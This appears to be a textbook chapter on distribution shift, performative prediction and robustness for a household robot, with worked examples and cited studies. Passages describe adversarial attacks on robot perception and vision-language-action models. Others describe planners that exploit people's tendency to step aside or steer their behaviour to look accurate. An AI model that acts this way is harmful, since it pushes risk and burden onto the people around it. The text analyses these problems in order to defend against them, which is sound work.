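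π is stable if L(π, π) ≤ L(π, π′) for every policy π′

π is optimal if L(π, π) ≤ L(π′, π′) for every policy π′

If engineers retrain a stable policy on the data it generates, they get the same policy back. An optimal policy has the lowest risk after people have reacted to it. Engineers cannot find an optimal policy from one policy's data alone, because they also need to know how people would react to other policies.

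Manufacturers usually respond to shift by retraining on the latest data, and Perdomo and colleagues prove when this process settles down. Their condition uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly people react. If two policies differ by a distance d in their parameters, their data distributions differ by at most εd. This difference is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when an example or a parameter changes. The strong convexity γ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction as the policy's parameters vary.

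Two policies a distance d apart produce sets of data that differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average losses on the two sets differ by at most βεd. Since each loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, their minima are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining each policy on its own data moves it to the minimum of its loss, so each round multiplies the distance between the policies by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable policy from any starting point.

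This calculation assumes unlimited data in every round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be less than half the limit for unlimited data. Getting within a distance δ of the stable policy then takes on the order of (1/(εδ))ᵐ examples per round, where m is how many numbers describe one example. With εδ = 0.1 and ten numbers per example, that is about ten billion examples, ignoring constant factors, and the formula gives far more for camera images, which contain thousands of numbers each.

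### A one-line model of clearance

Suppose the household robot keeps a clearance of r metres from people. After a month, the engineers check how far people strayed from their predicted paths and calculate the clearance that would have been enough. Say the result is

r′ = 0.5 + b·r

The half metre covers ordinary variation in how people walk. When the robot leaves people more room, they use it to cut across or to stop and talk, so their paths vary more. The number b is how much more they vary for each extra metre.

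With b = 0.4 and an initial clearance of 0.5 m, retraining gives 0.70, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.82 m, and the clearance settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83 m. With b = 1.2, retraining gives 1.10, 1.82, 2.68 and 3.72 m, and the clearance grows without limit. Each increase is a reasonable response to the latest month's data, but it also causes the next one. If the engineers choose r by minimising the squared difference between the clearance used and the clearance needed, β and γ are both 2 and the sensitivity is b. The theorem's condition is then b < 1, the same threshold below which the clearance settles in this model.

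Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, derive a condition of the same form for a robot that repeatedly recalibrates its safety distance. The effect of the safety distance on people's movements, multiplied by the effect of those movements on the distance the robot needs, must be less than 1. Even when the process eventually settles, ignoring people's reactions can make the robot unsafe in the meantime. In a simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, safety zones that should have contained 90% of a pedestrian's paths contained almost none in the early rounds.

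The stable clearance of 0.83 m may be a poor one. If the robot and a person are each half a metre wide, they need a hallway 1.83 m wide to pass each other. In a narrower hallway, the robot waits until everybody has gone. The engineers would find no reason in the data to change the clearance, because 0.83 m is right for the way people behave around a robot that keeps that distance.

### When retraining leads to the worst policy

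Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that a stable policy can even be the worst of all the candidates. Their example makes sense as a model of courtesy. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be how far the robot gives way to people, and z how far people give way in return. Giving way costs the robot time, but when both sides do it, they pass each other smoothly. Take the loss to be

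loss = θ²/2 − θz

and suppose people return 80% of the robot's courtesy, so that z = 0.8θ. Once people have reacted, the loss is 0.5θ² − 0.8θ², or −0.3θ². It is lowest, at −0.3, when the robot gives way fully, and highest, at zero, when it does not give way at all.

Retraining treats z as fixed. The loss is then lowest at θ = z, so each round replaces θ with 0.8θ. A robot that starts out fully courteous goes to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and approaches zero. People become less courteous at each step because the robot did, and the new data then seem to justify giving way even less. This example meets the convergence condition, since ε is 0.8 and γ/β is 1. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that there is a limit to how far apart stable and optimal policies can be. Here that limit is 1.6, which is uninformative because θ only ranges from 0 to 1.

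To find the optimal policy, engineers need to learn how people react to different policies. Miller and colleagues propose estimating a model of D first, then minimising the risk it predicts. They also give conditions under which this risk is convex, so that simple search methods work. For sequences of decisions, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods reached only a stable but suboptimal policy.

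### Conditions that a robot's policy is unlikely to meet

The convergence theorem, like the guarantee for DAgger, needs a strongly convex loss, which rules out deep networks. Perdomo and colleagues show that convexity without a minimum curvature is not enough, because retraining can then alternate between two extremes however weakly people react. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes D depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. This is more realistic, since people see what the robot does and not its weights. The loss can also be strongly convex in the predictions when it is not in the weights.

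A small change in the policy must also have only a small effect on people, and any threshold can break this condition. Suppose two children like to follow the robot around. Before each trip, the robot estimates the probability that they will be in the hallway. If the estimate is below one half, it goes through the hallway, and otherwise through the kitchen. Because the children follow it, any estimate below one half leads to data in which they are always in the hallway, and retraining raises the estimate to 1. The robot then goes through the kitchen, the hallway is empty, and retraining lowers the estimate to 0, so no estimate is stable.

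In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite a measured jump of this kind in Wisconsin, where public schools gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating was below a cutoff. Pupils just below the cutoff graduated more often than expected from the trend in the predictions.

Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable solution always exists if the system may choose at random among several models. They use no-regret learners, the methods behind the guarantee for DAgger. If such a learner produces one model per round and the system then picks among them at random each time, no single model would do better on the resulting data by more than the learner's regret. The proof makes no assumption about how people react. In the hallway example, the engineers can reach a stable solution by retraining on all the data so far instead of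 only the latest batch. The estimates are then 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching one half, and the robot takes each route about half the time. The children are still in its way on every trip, because stability only means that no other estimate would fit the data better.

Random choice is less of a remedy for policies that make a sequence of decisions. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proves that a mixture of policies can always reach local stability, which means that no change in its decisions would improve the average result when each situation is weighted by how often the current policies reach it. Global stability requires that no other policy would do better in the environments that the mixture causes, even a policy that reaches very different situations. In one of Mandal's examples, a mixture can be perfectly stable locally,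 but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

He also bounds the shortfall when the policy has only a limited effect, ε_P, on how the environment changes from step to step. The bound is of the order of γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where γ is now the discount factor, which determines how far ahead the robot plans. With γ = 0.99, a planning horizon of about 100 steps, and ε_P = 0.01, this is almost 10,000 before constants, but the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100.

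Mandal assumes that people react to the policy the robot picked for the current episode, not to the mixture. But a family that does not know which policy the robot picked this morning will react to how the robot has behaved over the past few weeks. The manufacturer could avoid this problem by assigning each home one policy at random and leaving it in place. It would still have to allow for time, because in the original theory the same policy always causes the same data, whereas a family behaves differently in its first week with a robot than in its tenth. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of models.

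### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stop moving without any retraining if its planner does not account for people making room for it. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how, once a crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a needless detour, although a safe path usually exists.

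Suppose a planner predicts that a person will keep walking at the same speed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. Three seconds ahead, the standard deviation of the person's position is 0.9 m, and a 95% interval is about 3.5 m wide. A few such intervals can fill a room, leaving the robot no path that the planner considers safe. Many researchers therefore tried to reduce the uncertainty by predicting each person's movement more precisely.

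Trautman argues that even perfect predictions of individuals would not solve the problem. If a person walks down the middle of a hallway 1.2 m wide, and the person and the robot are each 0.5 m wide, the gap on either side is 0.35 m and the robot does not fit. If the person moves 20 cm to one side, as most people would, the gap on the other side grows to 0.55 m, so the robot fits. A planner that treats the person's path as fixed cannot find this solution, however accurately it predicts that path. People who walk side by side cause the same difficulty in open spaces. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise attributes the robot's evasive manoeuvres to planning that does not account for people's cooperation. These manoeuvres can be dangerous. In one of Trautman's trials, the robot hit a wall while avoiding people.

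His solution was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over smooth paths for each person and for the robot. It then reduces the probability of combinations in which two paths come too close. In the combinations that remain likely, the people and the robot all bend their paths a little, and the robot follows its path from one of these combinations. An extended version also allows for uncertainty about where each person is going.

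Trautman tested the method against others in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in a total of 488 runs. At densities near one person per square metre, the extended version did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner whose predictions left out cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version and twice as often as the basic one. A widely used method that only reacts to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

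This is good evidence that people in that cafeteria made room for the robot and that predicting this helped the robot. However, overhead cameras tracked everyone in the area, an advantage over a household robot, which has to rely on its own view. The encounters were also short, and the people were just passing through. A family that meets the robot twenty times a day may get tired of making room, and a toddler or somebody carrying laundry may not make room at all.

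### Robots that exploit their influence

A robot that predicts people will step aside can also exploit this. Suppose its planner minimises delivery time and somebody is walking towards the robot in the hallway. Waiting would delay the robot by three seconds. If it keeps going, the person steps aside 99 times in 100, and the other time the robot brakes and loses five seconds. Keeping going therefore delays the robot by an average of 0.05 seconds, so it will always keep going, even when the person is on crutches.

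In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues built a planner for a self-driving car that used a model of how a human driver would respond to the car's actions. Nobody programmed specific tactics, but the car merged in front of the human driver to make them slow down, and at an intersection it backed up slightly so that they would go first. The same calculation produced both manoeuvres, including the courteous second one.

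A robot that aims only for accurate forecasts can still benefit from influencing people, as an example by Perdomo and colleagues shows. To adapt it to the household robot, suppose that 70% of the people who come out of the kitchen would normally pass the robot on the left. The robot makes room on the side where it expects them, which draws more people to that side. For every 10 percentage points that its forecast is above 50%, the share who pass on the left rises by 2 points. The forecast is stable at 75%, because 75% of people then pass on the left. But a forecast of 83% has the lowest squared error, even though only 77% then do so. The exaggerated forecast pushes more people towards the more common choice, which makes them easier to predict.

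Retraining on past data does not reward this kind of exaggeration, because it treats people's behaviour as given. That is an advantage of stable policies over optimal ones, though in the courtesy example retraining also removed an influence that benefited everyone. Engineers who want the robot to anticipate reactions can instead include the burden on other people in the loss. In the hallway, the robot would wait if the loss added a penalty of about three seconds or more each time the robot made somebody step aside. If the penalty is too high, the robot never passes anyone and freezes again.

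### Evidence on how people adapt

Interest in a new robot can fade quickly. In a study published in 2004, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues placed two talking robots in a Japanese primary school for 18 days and used wireless tags to count the children's visits. Contact was frequent in the first week and fell sharply by the second, although some children kept coming. Engineers who calibrated a household robot with data from its first week in a home with children might greatly overestimate how often a child will be near it later.

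People can keep trusting a robot after seeing it perform badly. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had 26 people follow a guide robot in a building and then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. Because all 13 people in that half followed it, we can estimate with 95% confidence that at least 79% of people would follow a robot they had seen guide badly. Participants may have suspected that the fire was not real, so the result may not carry over to a serious emergency.

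This kind of trust could cancel out a safety improvement in a household robot. Suppose version 1 fails to stop in 2% of the cases where someone crosses its path, and residents notice and jump back in 90% of those failures, so it hits someone in 0.2% of cases. Version 2 fails half as often, but after months without an incident residents pay less attention and jump back only 60% of the time. It then hits someone in 0.4% of cases, twice as often as version 1, even though a test of the detector alone would show only the improvement.

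In a 2016 study, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and observed 67 people who met the apparently driverless car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most encounters went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as people were about to step out. The study captured only first reactions. In 2018, Adam Millard-Ball used a game-theory model to predict that pedestrians would later learn to step out in front of such cars with impunity, because the cars are designed to avoid risk. The prediction does not assume that pedestrians want to obstruct the cars.

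A manufacturer can measure how people react to its robot with a randomised experiment. Suppose it sets the clearance to 0.6 m in 50 randomly chosen homes and to 1.0 m in another 50. After a month, the clearance that people's movements require averages 0.74 m in the first group and 0.90 m in the second. Dividing this 0.16 m difference by the 0.4 m difference between the settings gives an estimate of 0.4 for b. If the required clearance varies between homes with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the 95% interval for b is about 0.2 to 0.6, well below the value of 1 at which retraining would stop converging. This estimate applies to residents who have lived with the robot for a month. To see whether b grows as people get used to the robot, the manufacturer would need to keep both settings in place and repeat the measurement later.

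## People who try to make the robot fail

Residents who adapt to a household robot usually want it to work, or at least to stay out of their way, but some people want it to fail. They can study the robot and then choose what it sees, so they can exploit a weakness on every trip that random testing would rarely reveal.

Suppose the detector misses anyone crouching under a striped blanket, and that such scenes make up 1 in 100,000 of the images in ordinary use. A test on 10,000 random images has a 90% chance of including none of them. At 20 trips a day, with one image per trip, the robot would meet such a scene by chance about once every 14 years. But a child who discovers that the robot keeps going when she hides under the blanket can repeat the trick whenever she likes, and the detector will miss her every time, even though its error rate on ordinary images hasn't changed.

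The worry is older than modern machine learning. *Intelligent machines and warfare*, an essay by Roberto Cordeschi and Guglielmo Tamburrini, describes how Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued after the Second World War against military uses of learning machines on epistemological grounds. Cordeschi and Tamburrini extend his argument to learning from examples and to the "other things being equal" conditions under which a model of adaptive behaviour holds. Those conditions do not stay fixed in war, because an opponent who works out which conditions a machine learned from has a reason to act outside them. In a 1960 article, Wiener also warned that a machine trained on war games might win by the rules of the game while sacrificing everything its country cared about.

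### Altered images, misleading signs and blocked paths

Most of the theory concerns attacks in which someone alters the image the network receives, often too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes a mobile robot that takes commands by gesture. Changing each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 256 made the network classify a "stop" gesture as "start". Altering an image directly requires access to the camera's data, which a visitor to a home would normally lack.

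Misleading signs and instructions require no such access. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that their image model CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on it. The household robot also takes spoken instructions, so a guest could tell it to carry the car keys outside. The robot may interpret the instruction correctly but make the mistake of obeying the wrong person, which a more accurate detector would not prevent.

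People can physically obstruct a robot even if it perceives everything correctly. If it always stops for people, it will stop for a teenager who stands in its way for fun. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

### Adversarial risk

Let U(x) be the set of altered versions of an image x that an adversary could produce. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define the adversarial risk of a detector h, which they call robust risk, as

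R_U(h) = E[ max over z in U(x) of loss(y, h(z)) ]

The pair (x, y) comes from the usual distribution P. With the 0–1 loss, the adversarial risk is the probability that at least one allowed change to the next image makes the detector wrong. If the detector is wrong on 2% of unaltered images, and some allowed change would make it wrong on another 30%, this risk is 32%.

Hoeffding's inequality still applies to a detector chosen beforehand, because the worst loss on each image is again a number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.36 points, as before. Finding the worst loss is hard. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, note that deciding whether any harmful change to an image exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every network. Engineers usually run a fast approximate search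 instead, which can miss a harmful change and make the detector look safer than it is. Certified methods calculate a proven upper limit on the loss, but this limit may be far higher than the true worst loss.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, derive upper and lower bounds on adversarial risk for support vector methods, a family of simpler predictors. Engineers can calculate these bounds without separate test data, and for several sets of adversarial changes, including stronger ones than those used in training. One of the paper's examples is a car that must recognise a warning sign with a sticker on it.

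These bounds still require the unaltered examples to be i.i.d. The adversary in the definition can alter a situation but cannot choose which situation arises, whereas the child with the blanket also decides when to be in the hallway. The bounds also cover only the changes in U, so a detector with zero adversarial risk for small pixel changes may still miss her. Nobody can list every disguise a child might think of.

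### Why a vote can be more robust than any single detector

The most common defence is adversarial training, which minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause on each training image. Montasser and colleagues proved that this can fail with any amount of data, even for a class of detectors with VC dimension 1.

Their construction can be adapted to 300 rooms, each with a person in the robot's path. Every candidate detector is right about the unaltered image of every room, but each has blind spots in exactly 100 rooms, where a particular alteration to the image makes it report a clear path. There is one candidate for each possible choice of 100 rooms, and no two candidates are fooled by the same altered image. The robot works in 200 of the rooms, so the candidate whose blind spots are all in the other 100 has none where the robot works.

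The engineers draw 100 images at random from the robot's rooms. They can choose a candidate with no blind spots in the rooms they have seen, but its 100 blind spots must be among the 200 or more rooms they have not seen. At least half of those are rooms where the robot works, and the engineers cannot tell from the data which ones. On average, at least 50 of the blind spots are in the robot's 200 rooms, so the average adversarial risk is at least 25%. A larger sample does not help, because the same argument works with more rooms.

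A majority vote of three candidates solves the problem, because an alteration that fools one of them leaves the other two right. But the vote is not one of the candidates, so a learner that must answer with a candidate from its class can't use it. Such a learner is called proper, and one that can answer with any rule is called improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can always succeed if the class has a finite VC dimension. Restricting the form of the answer made learning slow in Pitt and Valiant's example, but here the same kind of restriction makes it impossible.

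The 2019 bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension d. Two preprints, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), have since removed this exponential growth. Both methods train candidates on random parts of the sample and combine their predictions by vote. If a perfect candidate exists, a candidate trained on an example is right about all of that example's allowed alterations. It can therefore be wrong about an example in the sample only if it was not trained on that example.

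Hanneke and Shaeiri count these omissions to show that if engineers remove each example in turn and retrain, an adversary can fool the vote on at most 60d of the removed examples. For d = 10 and 10,000 images, that limit is 6%. Whatever U contains, robust learning needs the same number of examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This compares the worst cases over all distributions, so robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning for a particular distribution. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and co-authors in which ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples, while robust learning needs more as the number of measurements per example grows.

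Computing time is a separate obstacle. Montasser proves that a learner that relies on a robust training routine may have to run it up to 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 times, or 2,047 times for d = 10, although many common classes need far fewer runs. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) construct a task that a simple linear rule solves on unaltered data. A robust solution exists, and relatively few examples contain enough information to identify it, but no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through averages can find it. Most standard training methods essentially use data this way.

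### What adversarial training did to robots

The robot in the 2021 experiments by Lechner and colleagues follows its operator from about a metre away. One network recognises the gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another turns laser scans into movements. The researchers tested several versions of each network in seven scenarios, such as driving around a table or down a narrow hallway.

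With standard training, the gesture network made two mistakes that switched the robot on or off. It also made two after adversarial training against changes of one colour step, but 18 after training against changes of two steps. For the laser network, the researchers used a certified method to guarantee that the robot would never drive forwards when the scan showed an obstacle within 20 cm in front of it. They trained three versions with increasingly strict definitions of an obstacle, which completed five, four and none of the seven scenarios. A network trained without the guarantee completed all seven, but an adversary could make it drive the robot towards a large object 10 cm away.

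With only seven scenarios, the difference between seven and five successes may be due to chance, but the drop to zero is too large to be explained that way. The score counts every incomplete run as a failure, so it does not show how many failures would have endangered anyone.

In 2022, Lechner and colleagues tested 456 models to see whether larger networks and newer training methods helped. In simulated driving, most models with standard training completed 200 runs in familiar conditions without leaving the road, but none of those with strong adversarial training drove safely. Adversarial training is a defence against small pixel changes, but it also made the results much worse in autumn scenes, which the training data did not include.

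The results for gestures were better. The most accurate model with standard training recognised 94.1% of new images, but only 0.8% of images in a separate set after an attack. A large vision transformer with an improved form of adversarial training recognised 88.9% and 89.7%, respectively. If these figures carried over to a home, the second model would make fewer mistakes overall once an adversary altered more than about 5.5% of the images. If a mistake under attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about 0.6%. But the figures come from one method of attack, and a stronger method might cause more errors.

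The researchers conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. This conclusion fits the driving results better than the gesture results. Their laser networks with a guarantee also remained below 80% accuracy, the level the earlier trials suggested a robot needs.

### Vision-language-action models under attack

Recent robot models are also vulnerable. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, cites 2025 work by Taowen Wang and colleagues in which adversarial inputs reduced task success by up to 100% in simulated and physical tests. That figure is the worst result, and the average reduction may be much smaller.

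*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports tests of two models on a physical robot with an adversarial object in view. On two tasks, the object cut the success rate of the model RDT from 55% to 23% and from 65% to 28%, and that of π0 from 76% to 36% and from 72% to 35%. The attack was 82–84% as effective as it was in simulation. Success still fell by 14.3–18.6% when only one of the robot's cameras had the object in view.

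Fei and colleagues found in simulation that an unfamiliar object can lower the success rate even if nobody designed it to do so. To isolate the effect of the adversarial design, testers would have to compare the adversarial object with an ordinary one of the same size in the same place. Many models fail even without an adversary. The survey mentions a test of seven models in automatically generated scenes, where average success rates on four tasks ranged from 0.5% to 12.4%.

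Success rates can also miss some of the effect of an altered input, which may change a robot's movements without making it fail. For this reason, *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) recommends that benchmarks measure how a robot behaves as well as whether it completes the task. If a household robot swung its arm through the space where a child was standing but still delivered the glass, a benchmark that measured only completion would count the task as a success.

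### Learning without a distribution

Online learning, the theory behind the guarantee for DAgger, makes no assumption about where the data come from. Suppose the household robot has N = 10 policies for getting through the hallway and uses one on each of T = 1,000 trips. For each trip, an adversary assigns every policy any loss it likes between 0 and 1, without knowing which policy the robot is about to pick.

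The standard algorithm, Hedge, gives each policy a weight of 1 at the start and picks policies at random in proportion to their weights. After each trip, it multiplies every policy's weight by exp(−η · loss), where η is a learning rate. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates a bound from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. The expected total loss exceeds that of the best single policy by at most

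ln N / η + ηT/8

With η = √(8 ln N / T), the bound equals √(T ln N / 2). For 10 policies and 1,000 trips, η is about 0.136 and the bound is about 34 units of loss, or 3.4 percentage points per trip.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at N and ends at no less than the weight of the best policy, exp(−η · L_best), where L_best is that policy's total loss. Each trip multiplies the sum by the average of exp(−η · loss) over the robot's random choice. By Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most exp(−η · expected loss + η²/8). Multiplying these factors over all the trips and comparing the result with the final weight of the best policy gives the bound. Seldin gives a simpler proof, but its bound is twice as large, 68 units in this example.

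Dividing the bound by T gives √(ln N / (2T)), which is the finite-class margin from statistical learning without its δ term. Both proofs use Hoeffding's lemma, but here the randomness comes from the robot's choices instead of the data, so the adversary must not know each choice in advance.

Hedge requires the loss that every policy would have had on every trip, but a real robot can measure only the loss of the policy it used. For this harder problem, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) quotes a bound of √(7TN ln N) for EXP3, a standard algorithm. In the example, that is 401 units, or 40 points per trip.

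Even the smaller bound does not guarantee safety. If all ten policies would bump into somebody on 300 of the 1,000 trips, the bound allows 334 collisions. If one policy would never bump into anyone, the bound still allows 34 collisions while the algorithm learns which policy that is, and a low average loss later does not help the people hit in the meantime.

### When the adversary reacts to past actions

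Regret is also misleading when the adversary reacts to what the robot did earlier. Suppose two children block the robot on its first trip. One of its policies is to say "please let me through", and another is to wait silently. If it speaks, the children find this funny and block it on all 999 later trips, whatever it does. If it stays silent, they lose interest and never block it again.

A robot that speaks on the first trip loses one unit on each of the 999 later trips. Its regret for those trips is zero, because the standard definition keeps the children's behaviour as it was and changes only the robot's action, and by then every policy would have had the same loss. The calculation leaves out that a robot silent from the start would have had no trouble on those later trips.

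Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the robot's loss with what a fixed policy would have lost if the robot had used it from the beginning and the adversary had reacted to it. In the example, policy regret is 999 units. They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret small against every adversary. A robot with ten policies must choose at least one of them with a probability of 10% or more on the first trip. If an adversary punishes that choice on every later trip, the expected policy regret is about 100 units over 1,000 trips. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

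The robot can do better if the adversary reacts only to the last m trips. It can then keep each policy for a batch of trips, so that reactions to the previous policy die out, and learn from the average loss in each batch. Policy regret per trip then falls towards zero, but slowly. For ten policies and a memory of three trips, combining this method with EXP3 bounds the regret at about 15 points per trip after a million trips, which would take one household 137 years at 20 trips a day.

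### Children who obstruct robots

In 2015, Dražen Brščić and colleagues reported that children repeatedly blocked the way of a robot they had put in a Japanese shopping mall, and that some insulted, kicked or punched it. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had treated a mall robot badly. Most had done so because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed it, and about half believed that the robot could perceive what they were doing. The interviews suggest that the robot's response can be part of the attraction, but they do not show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers interviewed only children who had misbehaved.

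Brščić and colleagues also built a statistical model of when abuse was likely. The robot used it to leave before trouble started, moving towards taller people, who were probably adults. This reduced abuse in the mall. But many of the children there were probably meeting the robot for the first time, and children who live with one might turn its escapes into a game of chase.

A manufacturer could run a randomised experiment like the one for clearance, in which some homes get a robot that speaks when somebody blocks it and others get one that waits silently. If each home kept the same version throughout, the comparison would include the children's reactions to that version, as policy regret requires.

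## Training a robot for conditions it has not seen

An experiment in customers' homes shows how people treat a robot, but only after the manufacturer has sold it. Engineers can also prepare for distribution shift before the first delivery by changing the training data or the objective that training minimises. Each of these methods replaces the assumption that training and deployment have the same distribution with a weaker assumption.

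### Importance weighting

Suppose the manufacturer wants to sell its robot to the retirement complex, where wheelchair users make up 10% of encounters. It has recorded 10,000 encounters elsewhere, and only 100 of them, or 1%, involve a wheelchair user. Importance weighting makes these records stand in for the complex by giving each one the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

which is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. If the labelling rule is the same in both places, and f(x) is again the detector's expected loss on image x, then

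R_Q = Σ Q(x) · f(x) = Σ P(x) · w(x) · f(x)

so the weighted average loss on the old records estimates the risk in the new place. Each encounter with a wheelchair user gets a weight of 10%/1%, or 10, and every other encounter gets 90%/99%, or about 0.91.

The weights change which of the two detectors compared earlier looks better. In the unweighted records, the one that errs on 35% of wheelchair users looks slightly better than the one that errs on 20% of them. With the weights, the first has an estimated error rate of 4.2% and the second 2.9%, so the engineers would choose the second.

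Weighting has a cost in precision. If every error had the same variance, the weighted average would be as precise as an unweighted one from

effective n = (Σw)² / Σw²

examples. Here Σw is 10,000 and Σw² is about 18,200, so the effective n is about 5,500. For the chosen detector this is optimistic, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 wheelchair users, where errors are common and each counts ten times. Its weighted estimate of 2.9% has a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points, which is what about 1,400 encounters recorded in the complex itself would give.

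The method fails if a group is missing from training. Suppose people with walking frames make up 5% of encounters in the complex but are absent from the training records. Their weight would be 5% divided by zero, which is undefined. The records represent only the other 95% of encounters, so the estimate can be up to 5 points too low, and reweighting them cannot correct this.

Reweighting also fails if the engineers have the ratio wrong. If wheelchair users turn out to make up 30% of encounters, the detector's error rate is 6.7%, not 2.9%. Images don't come with a list of groups to count, so engineers usually estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. With equal numbers of each, an image that the classifier gives probability c of being new gets the weight c/(1 − c). If the new home has unfamiliar wallpaper, the classifier can recognise every old image as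 old, so all their weights are close to zero.

Weights can matter less in training than in testing. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed that weights are unnecessary in training if there is enough data and the class of candidate rules contains the true one. They help when even the best candidate must fit some groups less well in order to fit others better. In 2019, Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that the effect of weights on deep networks fades as training continues. A network that can fit every training example does not have to sacrifice its fit on one group to improve it on another, whatever the weights are.

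The best training data need not resemble the data a robot meets in use. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves this for learners with limited computing time. In one of his constructions, a secret key of, say, 100 bits determines all the correct answers. Ordinary examples do not help an efficient learner find the key, but the labels of 100 special examples are the key's bits. These examples almost never occur in use, so training on typical data fails, while training on the special examples alone reveals the key and therefore every other answer. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as most cryptography does, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples have the same property. Even so, the result gives manufacturers a reason not to assume that the ideal training set matches the conditions in their customers'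 homes.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

If the engineers do not know the new distribution, they can prepare for a whole set of possible ones. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the detector h that solves

min over h of ( max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of R_Q(h) )

where D is a measure of distance between distributions and ρ is the radius of the set. The method requires only that the deployment distribution lie within the radius. Adversarial training is a close relative, in which the worst case moves each image by a limited amount instead of changing how common the images are.

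The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. Suppose D is the total variation distance and the loss is 0 or 1. The worst distribution moves probability ρ from scenes where the detector is right to scenes where it is wrong, so the worst risk is R_P + ρ. Every detector's risk rises by the same amount, so the method picks the one with the lowest average error on the training distribution, which is the detector that errs on 35% of wheelchair users. Weihua Hu and colleagues proved in 2018 that the method also picks the detector with the lowest average error for a large family of distances. With a graded loss the method may pick a different detector, but to protect wheelchair users reliably, the engineers have to specify which changes they consider possible.

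Suppose only the share of wheelchair users can change, by at most ρ. The table compares detectors A and B with a third, C, which makes more errors on people who walk and fewer on wheelchair users. The last three columns give each detector's worst risk for three values of ρ.

| Detector | Errors, people who walk | Errors, wheelchair users | ρ = 0 | ρ = 9 points | ρ = 19 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
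| A | 1% | 20% | 1.19% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| B | 0.8% | 35% | 1.14% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| C | 3% | 5% | 3.02% | 3.2% | 3.4% |

B is best with no protection, A is best for a radius of 9 points, and C is best for any radius above about 11. If the engineers choose C and the share of wheelchair users then stays at 1%, the robot makes 183 more errors per 10,000 encounters than with A. A small radius may exclude the place where the robot ends up, and a large one makes the robot perform worse everywhere else. The engineers cannot determine from the old homes' data how large the radius should be.

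The group version avoids choosing a radius. The engineers name the groups in advance and minimise the risk of the worst-off one:

min over h of ( max over groups g of R_g(h) )

The risk of any mixture of groups is an average of the groups' risks, so if a detector's risk is at most 5% for every group, it is at most 5% for every mixture. This version picks C, and the engineers do not need to know how many wheelchair users live in any given place. But they must label the group in each training example and have enough examples of each group. For 100 encounters with wheelchair users, Hoeffding's margin for the error rate is 13.6 percentage points. If only ten of those encounters took place in a dim hallway, the data contain almost nothing about wheelchair users in dim hallways. The method also does not limit the risk for a group that the engineers did not think to define.

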